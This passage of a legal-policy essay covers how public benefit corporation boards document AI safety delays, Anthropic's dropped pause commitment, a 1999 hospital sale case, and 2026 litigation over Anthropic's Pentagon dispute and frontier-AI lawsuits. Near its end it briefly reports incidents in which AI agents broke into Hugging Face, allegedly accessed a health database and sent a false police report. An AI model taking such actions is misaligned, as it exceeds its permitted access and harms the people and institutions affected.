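| Evidence | Four of ten simulated attacks succeeded. The testers warn that ten is a small sample. An outside reviewer confirmed the result but doubts that real attackers would do as well. |
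| Alternatives | The board considered an immediate release with monitoring, access for 20 vetted customers, and a 30-day delay. It gives a reason for rejecting each. |
| Dissent | One director preferred access for vetted customers because a competitor will probably release a similar model within weeks. |
| Conflicts | One director owns a large stake in that competitor. She disclosed it, left the room and did not vote. |
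| Review | The board will look at new test results on day 30 and vote again by day 60. |

The finance chief could add a rough calculation. Suppose an attack using the model would cost the company $20 billion in legal claims and lost business, and the filter would reduce the chance of one from 3 percent to 1 percent. The expected saving would be:

(0.03 − 0.01) × $20 billion = $400 million.

On those figures the delay pays for itself, and even an ordinary company could defend it as good business. If the filter reduced the chance by only one percentage point, the saving would be $200 million and the delay would leave stockholders $200 million worse off. A PBC's directors could still approve it, but they would have to judge that protecting three million people from a blackout was worth the difference. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities with much confidence, so the minute should present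 the calculation as one consideration among several.

Now suppose a stockholder with enough shares sues over the lost $400 million, having first made a books-and-records demand.

The stockholder must show that the directors failed to inform themselves, and a short minute does not prove that. But if the company has no other records to hand over, the stockholder can argue, as Boeing's investors did, that none ever existed. If the files contain no test results or cost estimate, a judge might let the case continue. The full minute makes this argument very unlikely to succeed, because it shows that the directors saw evidence on all three interests and knew the weaknesses of that evidence.

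The thin minute doesn't show that the directors were disinterested, because it doesn't record anyone leaving the room. The stockholder might learn of the director's stake from a questionnaire about board members' independence, and then allege that she helped delay a rival product. Section 365(b) protects each director according to that director's own decision, so her conflict would not automatically remove the others' protection. They would still have to spend time and money proving that she had taken no part.

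The minutes make almost no difference to a claim of waste. A sensible person could give up $400 million to lower the risk of a blackout, whether or not the secretary wrote down why. If the directors voted for the delay knowing that engineers had already finished the filter, even thorough minutes would not make it a reasonable exchange.

The thin minute mentions the purpose but neither of the other two interests, so it doesn't show that the directors balanced the three at all. Suppose the stockholder also finds a board slide showing that the company's new data centre was running two months late. That would be a plausible alternative reason for the delay, and nothing in the minute would rebut it. The full minute could mention the data centre and explain that the company had rented enough capacity elsewhere. A decision can have two honest reasons, so if the data centre did influence this one,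 the directors should record that too.

The directors would probably win in the end with either minute. The full minute would give them a good chance of winning on a motion to dismiss, before the stockholder could read anyone's messages. With the thin one, they might first face a year or more of evidence-gathering, and some would surely be tempted to settle.

The full minute has this value only if it is written promptly. If the secretary drafts it within a few days and the directors approve it at their next meeting, it is evidence of what they thought at the time. The same text written after the first letter from a stockholder's lawyer may look like a reconstruction.

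Sharma suggests that companies do some of this work before any crisis. Boards would decide who may order a pause and ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay before approving a launch. They would also require anyone who overrides a safeguard to record the reasons before the release. If a board had already modelled such a delay, nobody could accuse it of inventing the cost estimate during a crisis.

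### The risks of a candid record

Candid minutes can be used against the company. If the company releases the model on day 60 and an attacker then uses it to cause a blackout, the victims' lawyers will ask for the minute in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents. They will cite the four successful attacks to show that the company knew of the danger. A stockholder who thought the delay was foolish would quote the dissenting director.

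If the minutes left these facts out, the testers' report and the engineers' messages would usually still exist, and a court could order the company to produce them. The board would then appear never to have discussed a danger its own staff had documented, which was roughly the position of Boeing's directors. It is usually better for the minutes to record both the bad news and the board's response.

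Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain or give legal advice. It does not protect the test results, the estimate of lost sales or the business reasons for a delay, even if the company copies a lawyer into the email. The company should record legal advice in a separate part of the minutes, so that it can remove that part before handing over the rest. If the advice is mixed with the business reasons, the company may struggle to protect the advice, or may have to withhold the reasons it wants the judge to read.

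Directors can also lose the privilege. If they defend themselves by saying they followed their lawyers' advice, they will normally have to disclose it. Delaware courts can order a company to show privileged documents to its own stockholders for good cause, but rarely do. Giving a legal memorandum to an outside evaluator such as METR could also end the memorandum's protection. Sharing one with the LTBT could raise the same problem, because the LTBT is legally separate from Anthropic. The two might persuade a court that they have a common legal interest, but it would be safer for Anthropic to send the trustees the test results and the business reasons, and to get legal advice before sending anything from its lawyers.

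A safety record could help an attacker if, for example, the minutes explained exactly how the model broke into the power company's network. The board could instead record the number of successful attacks and the name of the full report in the minutes, and keep the technical details in a file that only a few people can open. A court can restrict access to that file during a lawsuit, but details are easier to protect if they were never in the minutes.

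The review date needs as much care as the rest of the record. If nobody reviews the new tests by day 30, the company's own minute will show that the board missed its deadline. If the filter is finished but the model is still unreleased at day 90, the original reasons would no longer explain the delay, and the directors would need to make a new decision with new evidence and a new cost estimate.

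## Can a purpose justify any decision? Anthropic's pause commitment and a New York hospital

Good minutes can prove that directors considered the purpose in their charter, but a purpose as broad as Anthropic's may rule out very little. The board can defend delaying a dangerous model by saying that humanity is safer without it, or defend releasing it on the grounds that careful developers need to stay ahead of careless ones.

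Both explanations fit "the long-term benefit of humanity", and nobody will know for decades which was right. If the purpose supports either choice equally well, a court learns almost nothing from the fact that the board relied on it. Directors who wanted to please an investor or hide a missed deadline could give the same reason.

### Why critics distrust two goals

Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel gave the best-known version of this objection in *The Economic Structure of Corporate Law* (1991). They wrote that a manager told to serve both stockholders and the community "has been freed of both and is answerable to neither", because the manager can answer complaints from either group by citing the interests of the other.

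The economist Michael Jensen argued in a 2001 article that nobody can maximise two things at once unless the two always rise and fall together, so a manager with several goals needs to know how much of one to give up for another. Delaware's balancing requirement sets no such trade-off among the three interests it covers.

Suppose that releasing a model now instead of in two months would earn stockholders an extra $400 million, and that the directors value the added danger to the public at $300 million. If they weigh a dollar of public harm the same as a dollar of profit, release is better by $100 million. If they give public harm one and a half times the weight, it counts as $450 million (1.5 × $300 million), and delay is better by $50 million. Delay is better at any weight above about 1.33 (400 ÷ 300), but neither the statute nor Anthropic's charter specifies whether the weight should be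 above or below that figure.

The directors still couldn't justify every decision this way. If engineers had already removed the danger, a delay would cost $400 million and protect nobody, so no choice of weights would make it worthwhile. The greater difficulty is that the directors also supply the $300 million estimate, and they could defend almost any figure for a long-term benefit to humanity.

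Jensen's solution was for companies to pursue a single goal, their own long-run value, while governments make rules to prevent harm to outsiders. That works only if the rules are adequate, and many people in the AI industry think they are not.

The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita looked for evidence that corporate leaders act on promises to the public. In 2019 the heads of 181 large American companies signed a statement committing themselves to customers, employees and communities as well as stockholders. When Bebchuk and Tallarita asked the companies who had approved the signature, 48 replied, and only one said its board had. With Kobi Kastiel, they later examined more than 100 sales of companies to private equity funds in states with constituency statutes, which let directors protect employees and communities. The directors bargained for stockholders and often for executives,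 but obtained very little for anyone else. Delaware's balancing requirement is stricter than those statutes, so the findings may not fully apply to it.

In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Lévesque (2026) applies a similar criticism to AI companies. She compares Google, an ordinary company, with OpenAI and Anthropic, and concludes that all three resolve "any tensions in favor of financial interest". She attributes this mainly to the cost of AI, which forces companies to keep raising money. She notes that Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

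Easterbrook and Fischel feared managers who answer to nobody, while Lévesque thinks investors' interests always prevail. Bebchuk and Tallarita's work suggests how both could be partly right. If nobody can hold executives to a public goal, they will tend to follow their own incentives, and executives who own a lot of stock will usually care about its price.

Lévesque's conclusion is still too absolute. Anthropic gave up sales when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and the chair of OpenAI's safety committee testified that the committee had twice asked to delay a model. Lévesque could answer that a reputation for caution is good for business, but if she counts even costly caution as a financial strategy, her claim becomes as hard to disprove as the companies' claims about humanity.

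### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels by the danger they posed and set out the safeguards each level required. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures.

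Anthropic gave two main reasons for the commitment in 2023. Its staff would have a strong incentive to solve safety problems, because they could not move on to more powerful models until they did. And if other developers adopted similar policies, they might compete to be safer. The policy allowed Anthropic to loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as when a rogue state's recklessness threatened imminent catastrophe, but not in response to ordinary commercial competition.

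Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed the commitment. It describes a collective action problem, in which one developer's restraint achieves little unless others join in. If a careful company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and that company would lose its ability to do safety research and "advance the public benefit". Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

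The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. One threshold covers models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The policy recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use the model to become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan includes closer monitoring of its AI development, ambitious security research and an outside review, but Anthropic says it cannot guarantee how safe AI this advanced will be. It aims to follow the industry-wide recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

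Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old pause commitment as a "binary trigger". In its place, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports that explain whether it thinks a model's benefits to the world justify its risks. The company has replaced a rule with a judgment much like the balancing that section 365(a) already requires. Anthropic can now consider more facts, but outsiders will find it much harder to tell when it has broken its word.

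Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an online discussion of the policy change, includes a concession that people could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A critic replied that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company.

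Changing a promise openly before it applies has some merit. If Anthropic had waited until the old policy required it to stop training a valuable model, the same argument would have looked much more like an excuse. But a promise to pause is useful only when pausing would hurt the company, so it protects nobody if the company drops it once that looks likely. Competitors also existed in 2023, so critics can fairly ask why Anthropic made the commitment without an exception for competition.

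The argument about competitors also has no obvious limit, because any developer that thinks itself more careful than its rivals can use it to defend every release. Anthropic would be more constrained if it named a danger so serious that the company would stop even if nobody else did.

The charter permitted both versions of the policy, which is good evidence for the objection. A stockholder would have had little reason to sue over the change, since it removed a possible limit on profits, and the people the old commitment protected have no right to sue under the PBC statute. The revision could still matter in court if Anthropic's directors shelve a model in 2027, because a stockholder could quote the company's statement that a pause by one developer might leave the world less safe. The directors would have to explain why their decision was different, perhaps because they were withholding one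 product for a short time rather than halting development.

Anthropic has continued to revise the policy. Version 3.1 took effect on 2 April 2026 and version 3.4 on 8 July. Frequent updates make sense in a fast-moving field, but they weaken the policy as evidence that the company is applying a standard it chose long before a given decision.

### A hospital that found a new mission

In 1999 a New York judge had to decide whether the board of the Manhattan Eye, Ear and Throat Hospital, a charity, was following the hospital's purpose or had adapted that purpose to fit a deal. Founded in 1869, the hospital was among the leading specialty hospitals in the United States. Its charter committed it to running a hospital for patients with short-term illnesses and diseases of the eye, ear, nose or throat, performing plastic surgery, and teaching and doing research in those fields.

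The board agreed to sell the hospital's buildings for $41 million to the cancer centre Memorial Sloan Kettering and a property developer who planned an apartment block. The board would close the hospital and use much of the money for outpatient clinics in poorer parts of the city. The directors called this a return to the hospital's original mission of serving the poor.

Section 511 of New York's nonprofit law required a charity to get a court's approval before selling substantially all its assets. The hospital had to show the judge that the terms were fair and reasonable and that the sale would promote its purposes. The state's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, opposed the sale. After a 13-day hearing, the judge refused approval on both grounds (*Manhattan Eye, Ear & Throat Hosp. v. Spitzer*, Fried 1999). The order of events was the hospital's greatest problem.

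| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 1998 | The board's president, Lindsay Herkness, told another hospital group that the hospital was "very strong financially". |
| Mid-January 1999 | Sloan Kettering made an unexpected offer for the hospital. |
| 5 February | The hospital hired an adviser who would earn 1 percent of the price if a deal closed. |
| 22 February | The board voted to sell. The minutes record no discussion of how it would use the money. |
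| 29 April | The minutes mention the "original mission" for the first time, four days after the *New York Times* reported that the hospital was for sale. |
| 5 May | The board accepted the $41 million offer. |
| July | State health officials asked for a business plan for the clinics. The hospital had none, so it hired consultants to write one in support of the idea. |
| 21 September | The board accepted the plan and authorised its lawyers to ask the court for approval. |

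The directors had therefore voted to sell two months before their minutes mentioned the mission that was supposed to justify the sale. They had not studied whether the clinics were needed or could survive, nor had they consulted the hospital's doctors. Fried wrote that a careful look at the purposes "should have determined the need to sell, not vice versa".

The directors' treatment of other offers also hurt their case. Continuum, a hospital network, offered to keep the hospital open, cover its losses for five years and invest up to $15 million. Lenox Hill, another hospital, offered at least $3 million a year for ten years. A board that mainly wanted to save the hospital would have examined both offers closely. But the adviser left the five-year guarantee out of his account of Continuum's offer, and the directors kept asking Continuum to bid for the buildings. Continuum also wanted the directors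 to resign, and Fried thought they had "confused preservation of the Hospital with preservation of the Board".

At the final price, the adviser's 1 percent fee came to $410,000, on top of a $100,000 retainer. Two directors did not know about the percentage fee, and the full board never discussed whether it might affect the adviser's recommendation. Fried did not find that the fee had affected the recommendation, but he could not be confident that the advice was disinterested.

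The board's records further weakened its case. In December 1998 twenty doctors had told the directors about problems at the hospital, but the official minutes took up one page and did not describe the complaints. A director testified that a corporate lawyer learns to keep minutes "sanitized". The court then ordered the hospital to produce its staff's notes of the meeting, which filled 26 single-spaced pages.

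The hospital also argued that it could run the clinics without amending its charter, although its board had authorised an amendment in April to allow them. Fried took the vote as evidence that the directors knew they were adopting a new purpose.

Becker's ASC's *The Tax-Exempt Board Fiduciary Duties in the Context of Evaluating Strategic Alternatives* points out that the court criticised the directors for neglecting the charity's purpose, not for enriching themselves. The legal test was whether the sale served this hospital's purposes. Fried did not hold that clinics for the poor were less valuable than eye surgery, and he accepted that the cancer centre would make excellent use of the building. The hospital later became part of Lenox Hill, which suggests that the directors had given up on it too soon.

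### Why the judge could look so closely

Fried had powers that a Delaware judge reviewing a decision to delay an AI model would lack. Section 511 required the hospital to convince him, whereas a stockholder who sues a PBC's directors must first allege facts showing that the section 365(b) safe harbor doesn't cover the directors' decision. Fried also heard witnesses and ordered the hospital to hand over its notes before he decided, while many suits against company directors end before either side can question anyone.

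Fried justified this closer review by noting that a charity has no stockholders to watch over its directors. This hospital's board even chose its own successors. Charity directors also owe what New York lawyers call a duty of obedience, meaning they must be faithful to the charity's purposes. Fried held that they must first try to preserve the original mission and should abandon it only as "a carefully chosen option of last resort". PBC directors, by contrast, may sometimes put other interests ahead of the company's stated purpose.

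Under the business judgment rule, the hospital's directors might well have won. They had an appraisal, a report from a specialist adviser, and budgets forecasting losses of $3.4 million to $6.4 million for the year. A stockholder could have complained about the adviser's fee and how late the mission appeared, but would have struggled to show that the directors acted in bad faith or with gross negligence.

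The charter's wording also mattered. If the hospital's stated purpose had been to improve the health of New Yorkers, the clinics would have fitted it easily, and the board could have argued much more convincingly that the sale promoted the hospital's purposes. Fried could still have objected to the price and the missing studies. Anthropic's purpose is closer to this hypothetical one than to the hospital's real one, so even a judge with Fried's powers would find it harder to say that the company had abandoned its purpose.

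### Cloudflare and the limits of a careful process

Delaware judges sometimes look behind a board's stated reasons, as Laster did when he temporarily blocked the internet company Cloudflare's new share structure in October 2026. The founders, Matthew Prince and Michelle Zatlyn, wanted to sell much of their stock and keep control. According to two lawsuits described in Bloomberg Law's *Cloudflare’s Restructuring Draws Legal Challenges From Investors* (2026), they could sell about $3.6 billion of new shares without losing any votes. The company said the plan would keep its longtime leaders engaged, according to Law360's *Cloudflare Investors Seek Block On Founder Control Plan*.

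A special committee had approved the plan. In *Cloudflare’s appeal won’t fix what’s broken in Delaware’s Chancery Court*, Sonnenfeld and Tian (2026) report that Laster found the directors independent and not negligent, and saw "all the outward signs of diligent and careful effort". He still thought the committee might have been serving the founders. According to Sonnenfeld and Tian, he based this partly on directors' use of the messaging app Signal and on Prince's temper.

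Sonnenfeld and Tian, who strongly oppose the ruling, argue that Delaware's Supreme Court has defined bad faith as knowing misconduct, and that a chief executive's hot temper does not prove it. Their objection is serious, though their summary may not fully reflect the 142-page opinion. Laster's finding was also only preliminary. He allowed an immediate appeal, and Cedar News' *Cloudflare Asks Top Delaware Court to Revive Stock Restructuring* (2026) reported on 19 November that Cloudflare had asked the state's Supreme Court to revive the plan. No decision was known by early December.

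If the ruling stands, independent directors, good advisers and full minutes may not protect a decision when other evidence suggests that the directors were doing what a powerful person wanted. But the Cloudflare plan would have given the founders a large personal benefit, and most safety delays don't give founders one. Laster was also applying section 144, which expressly requires good faith, while the PBC safe harbor does not list it.

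A stated reason is easier to attack when a contract limits the reasons a company may rely on. A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Reinstates CEO After AI-Aided Earnout Takeover* (2026) describes a March ruling against the video game company Krafton. After a trial, Lori Will, another judge on the court, held that Krafton had used a pretext to dismiss three executives of a studio it had bought, to avoid paying up to $250 million under the purchase agreement. She ordered Krafton to reinstate the studio's chief executive. A customer with a contract for an AI model might similarly be able to test whether safety was the real reason for withholding it, without overcoming the protections that directors have in stockholder suits.

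### Is long-term value any clearer?

Defenders of public benefit corporations can reply that directors of ordinary companies have an equally flexible excuse in long-term value, as the Chicago Cubs case showed. At both kinds of company, courts look at conflicts of interest and how the decision was made, and seldom ask whether it was wise. A vague public-benefit purpose therefore gives directors little extra protection.

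This answer works well for lawsuits but less well for accountability in general. Investors eventually learn whether a strategy made money, and at many companies they can replace the directors if it did not. There is no comparable published measure of humanity's long-term benefit, and Anthropic's public stockholders cannot vote out its board. Courts were never the main check on bad business strategies, so it is little comfort that they treat bad public-benefit strategies the same way.

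### Telling a reason from a pretext

A court can still judge whether directors believed what they said. The hospital and craigslist cases suggest several signs to look for, though Delaware law requires only some of them.

| Sign of a real reason | What Delaware law requires of a PBC |
|---|---|
| The reason appears in documents from before the decision | Directors must be informed when they decide. No PBC rule requires them to record their reasons. |
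| The company had already set criteria for such decisions | It must report its objectives and standards to stockholders every two years. It need not set tests for releasing a product. |
| The company treats similar cases alike | Nothing specific. Directors may change their minds. |
| The decision costs the people who make it | Nothing. Directors may approve a decision that also benefits stockholders, including themselves. |
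| Independent people made the decision | A director must be disinterested to use the safe harbor. The statute does not require a separate safety committee. |
| The charter's wording fits the decision closely | The charter must name at least one specific public benefit, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's broad wording has not faced a test in court. |

Timing is probably the most useful sign of whether safety motivated a delay, because directors cannot easily fake it once a court has the documents. If testers report a dangerous result a few days before the board delays the model, the safety explanation is at least plausible. But a board that decides on the delay and then asks for a safety study has repeated the hospital's mistake. An early report isn't conclusive, since a manager who wants a delay for another reason can commission a worrying one first.

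Criteria set in advance are also strong evidence, provided the company does not rewrite them whenever they become inconvenient. California goes further than Delaware by requiring large AI developers, under a 2025 law known as SB 53, to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Developers that make a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not prevent a developer from weakening its framework, but a court could compare the dated justification with the developer's later decisions.

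A company that delays one model over safety and releases a similar one a month later may have been dishonest about its reason for the delay, or it may have built a better filter in between. A stockholder would have the strongest case if two models had the same test results and safeguards, and the company delayed only the one whose data centre was not ready.

A decision that costs the directors money is less likely to be a disguised attempt to profit. But people also accept losses out of spite or for power. Newmark and Buckmaster spent months and substantial legal fees on measures that the court thought they had adopted to punish eBay. A decision that costs directors little can also be honest, because the safe choice is sometimes the profitable one.

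Independent decision-makers help most when they control where their information comes from. Most of the hospital's directors had no personal stake in the sale, but they depended on an adviser who would earn far more if it went ahead. An AI company's safety committee could be in a similar position if all its evidence came from managers whose bonuses depended on a launch date.

By these signs, Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview looks more convincing than its decision to drop the pause commitment. Anthropic announced the restriction together with test results and gave up revenue. The policy change removed a criterion set in advance and freed the company from a possible cost. Anthropic may have been sincere both times, but it would have more trouble proving its sincerity about the policy change.

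More specific wording in the charter would help a court most. For example, the charter could commit the company to withholding any model that substantially helps people build biological weapons until an outside reviewer has approved the model's safeguards. A judge could then ask whether the company had followed a fairly clear rule, without having to assess the future of humanity. But the rule might be out of date within a year, and the directors would need a stockholder vote to amend it. Anthropic could replace its promise to pause without a stockholder vote because the promise was in a policy, not in the charter.

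## Safety reasons in other courts: the Pentagon dispute and the California suits

Delaware's rules for public benefit corporations (PBCs) govern what directors owe the company and its stockholders, but they do not bind governments, customers or people whom a product injures. A board that restricts a model may have a complete defense against stockholder claims, but the company could still lose a large customer or be sued by someone who thinks it should have been more careful. In 2026 two federal courts examined why Anthropic restricts its models, and plaintiffs in several states sued AI companies over their safety claims and warnings.

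### What Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see how the military used the model.

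In autumn 2025 the department asked for a contract that allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, he argued that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible, and Anthropic thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The company said that giving up the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

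These emails would help Anthropic's directors in a stockholder suit because they give specific technical reasons, and Amodei wrote many of them before the government imposed any penalty. Anthropic later estimated that the government's response could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to accept the new term. He said that if it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. If he had validly used that law, Anthropic's charter would not have entitled it to refuse.

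Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

Two courts heard the dispute because Hegseth relied on two statutes. Anthropic (2026) said in its appeal brief that it was challenging one designation in Washington, under section 4713 of title 41, and a separate one in California, under section 3252 of title 10. Congress requires challenges under section 4713 to be filed directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

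### The California ruling: safety reasons as protected speech

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. Under the First Amendment, the government may not punish a company for speaking on a matter of public concern. Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for that response. The government then had to prove that it would have responded the same way without the speech.

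Lin held that Anthropic was engaging in protected speech when it explained "the practical and moral reasons" for its limits. She did not have to decide whether Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons. An ordinary company, or one with much weaker safety arguments, could have claimed the same protection.

Lin looked for the government's motive much as Delaware judges look for pretext. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum that Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. Michael wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet on 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice of its designation, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on a contract. Officials later discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model. Lin thought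 people who feared sabotage would not have behaved this way.

She also held that Anthropic did not fall under section 3252, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. She read the section as covering covert acts, not a supplier's open insistence on a contract term. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model after the military installed it, and that the department tested each new model first. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors.

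Lin quoted Anthropic's remark about its founding purpose only as background. Her reasoning on free speech, fair procedure and the definition of a supply-chain risk did not depend on Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation. She also noted that the department was free to choose another AI supplier, so good safety reasons did not entitle Anthropic to keep it as a customer.

The ruling left the designation under section 4713 in place. A week later, Michael said Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

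### The D.C. Circuit: what Anthropic does, not why

The appeals court had already refused in April to suspend the designation while the case continued, suggesting that it might give little weight to Anthropic's losses. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judicial interference in military procurement during a conflict.

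On 25 September the court ruled two to one against Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that section 4713 is broader than the statute Lin applied. It covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that this definition requires no bad motive. He accepted that Anthropic shaped Claude "with noble intentions" but wrote that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

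Anthropic argued that it had no remote switch to disable Claude. Katsas answered that the company influences the model's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the military cannot keep using old versions forever.

On free speech, the majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy for AI safety was protected, but found that it had not caused the exclusion. Here the company's founding purpose counted against it. In the long extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas reasoned that Anthropic had advocated such limits since its founding and had still won the $200 million agreement. The department acted only after contract negotiations broke down. He concluded that it was responding to the refusal, not to the company's opinions.

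| Issue | District court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a supply-chain risk | Covert sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Manipulation by anyone, whatever the motive |
| Why the government acted | Mainly to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Whether Anthropic needed notice first | Yes, since the government showed no urgency | No, since it could respond afterwards |
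| Role of the founding purpose | Background to the refusal | Evidence that speech was not the cause |

The two readings of the statutes can both be right, because the definitions differ. Katsas wrote that his court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. The disagreement about motive is harder to reconcile. Timing alone cannot settle it, because in his 26 February announcement Amodei both refused the contract term and publicly criticized the government.

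Some evidence before Lin suggests that the government had reasons beyond the contract. The government told her it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract allowed, so accepting the new term might not have protected the company. The same restrictions had also been in force for two years without causing any recorded distrust. But Hegseth's deadline was explicitly about the contract, and when it passed he carried out his threat.

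Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had not meant the statute to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government disliked. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Because she thought the statute did not authorise the government's action, she did not decide the free-speech claim.

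One of Michael's reasons for distrusting Anthropic was that an executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive military operation. The California record did not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability, objected to the operation or had some other concern. It contained no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop that use, and Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to it. A careful board would want its managers to ask how customers use a risky model, but a customer may conclude from such questions that the supplier will be unreliable in a crisis.

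Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The petition argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings in the executive's favour since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The request was still pending on 20 November, and no decision was known by early December.

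The September ruling would not help a stockholder much in Delaware. The court held that the government could exclude Anthropic, not that Anthropic had broken any law by refusing a contract term. Directors who had weighed the lost revenue against the risks of autonomous weapons could still rely on the section 365(b) safe harbor. But the ruling makes such losses easier to foresee, so a board facing a similar demand would be wise to consider the chance of a wider government ban as well as the value of the contract.

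### Suits that quote the companies' warnings

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Private plaintiffs can ask for a court order or the return of their money, but not damages. They must have lost money or property because of the practice. In 2023 California's Supreme Court let a doctors' association satisfy this requirement by showing that it had diverted staff time to oppose an insurer's policy, and other nonprofits may be able to do the same.

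On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division under this law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* alleges that the companies are building systems they neither understand nor control. It cites the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, and other incidents in which AI agents allegedly accessed an Australian health database and sent a false report to Philadelphia's police. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026) reports that the plaintiffs want the court to block further development of the most advanced models.

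After describing the incidents, the plaintiffs quote the companies' own warnings about AI: Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", Elon Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon", and Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that things go very badly. They use these remarks to allege that the companies know their products are dangerous and go ahead anyway. They make the same allegation against Google and Meta, which are not PBCs, so corporate form matters little to this part of their case.

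In some consumer cases, California courts decide whether a practice is unfair by weighing its usefulness against the harm it causes. A judge who applied that test would do a kind of balancing that Delaware law leaves to directors, and would not have to defer to the board's decision.

The companies will have strong replies. General warnings about AI do not show that a particular practice harmed the plaintiffs, and California judges can decline to use this law to settle complex questions of economic policy. Whether to halt an industry's research could easily count as such a question. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after being served, so no formal answer was due before mid-December.

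California filed its own suit against OpenAI on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times, in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026), reports the state's allegation that the July attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI had called the break-in a "warning shot", which shows that it took the incident seriously but is weak evidence of what it knew beforehand. The staff's earlier notice of suspicious activity could matter much more.

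The state sued under unfair-competition and nuisance law, which apply to businesses of every kind. The suit does not depend on OpenAI's charitable mission, although the attorney general had negotiated with the company in 2025 as a supervisor of charities. The Unfair Competition Law lets the attorney general seek a court order and civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. OpenAI's formal answer to this suit was not due before mid-December either.

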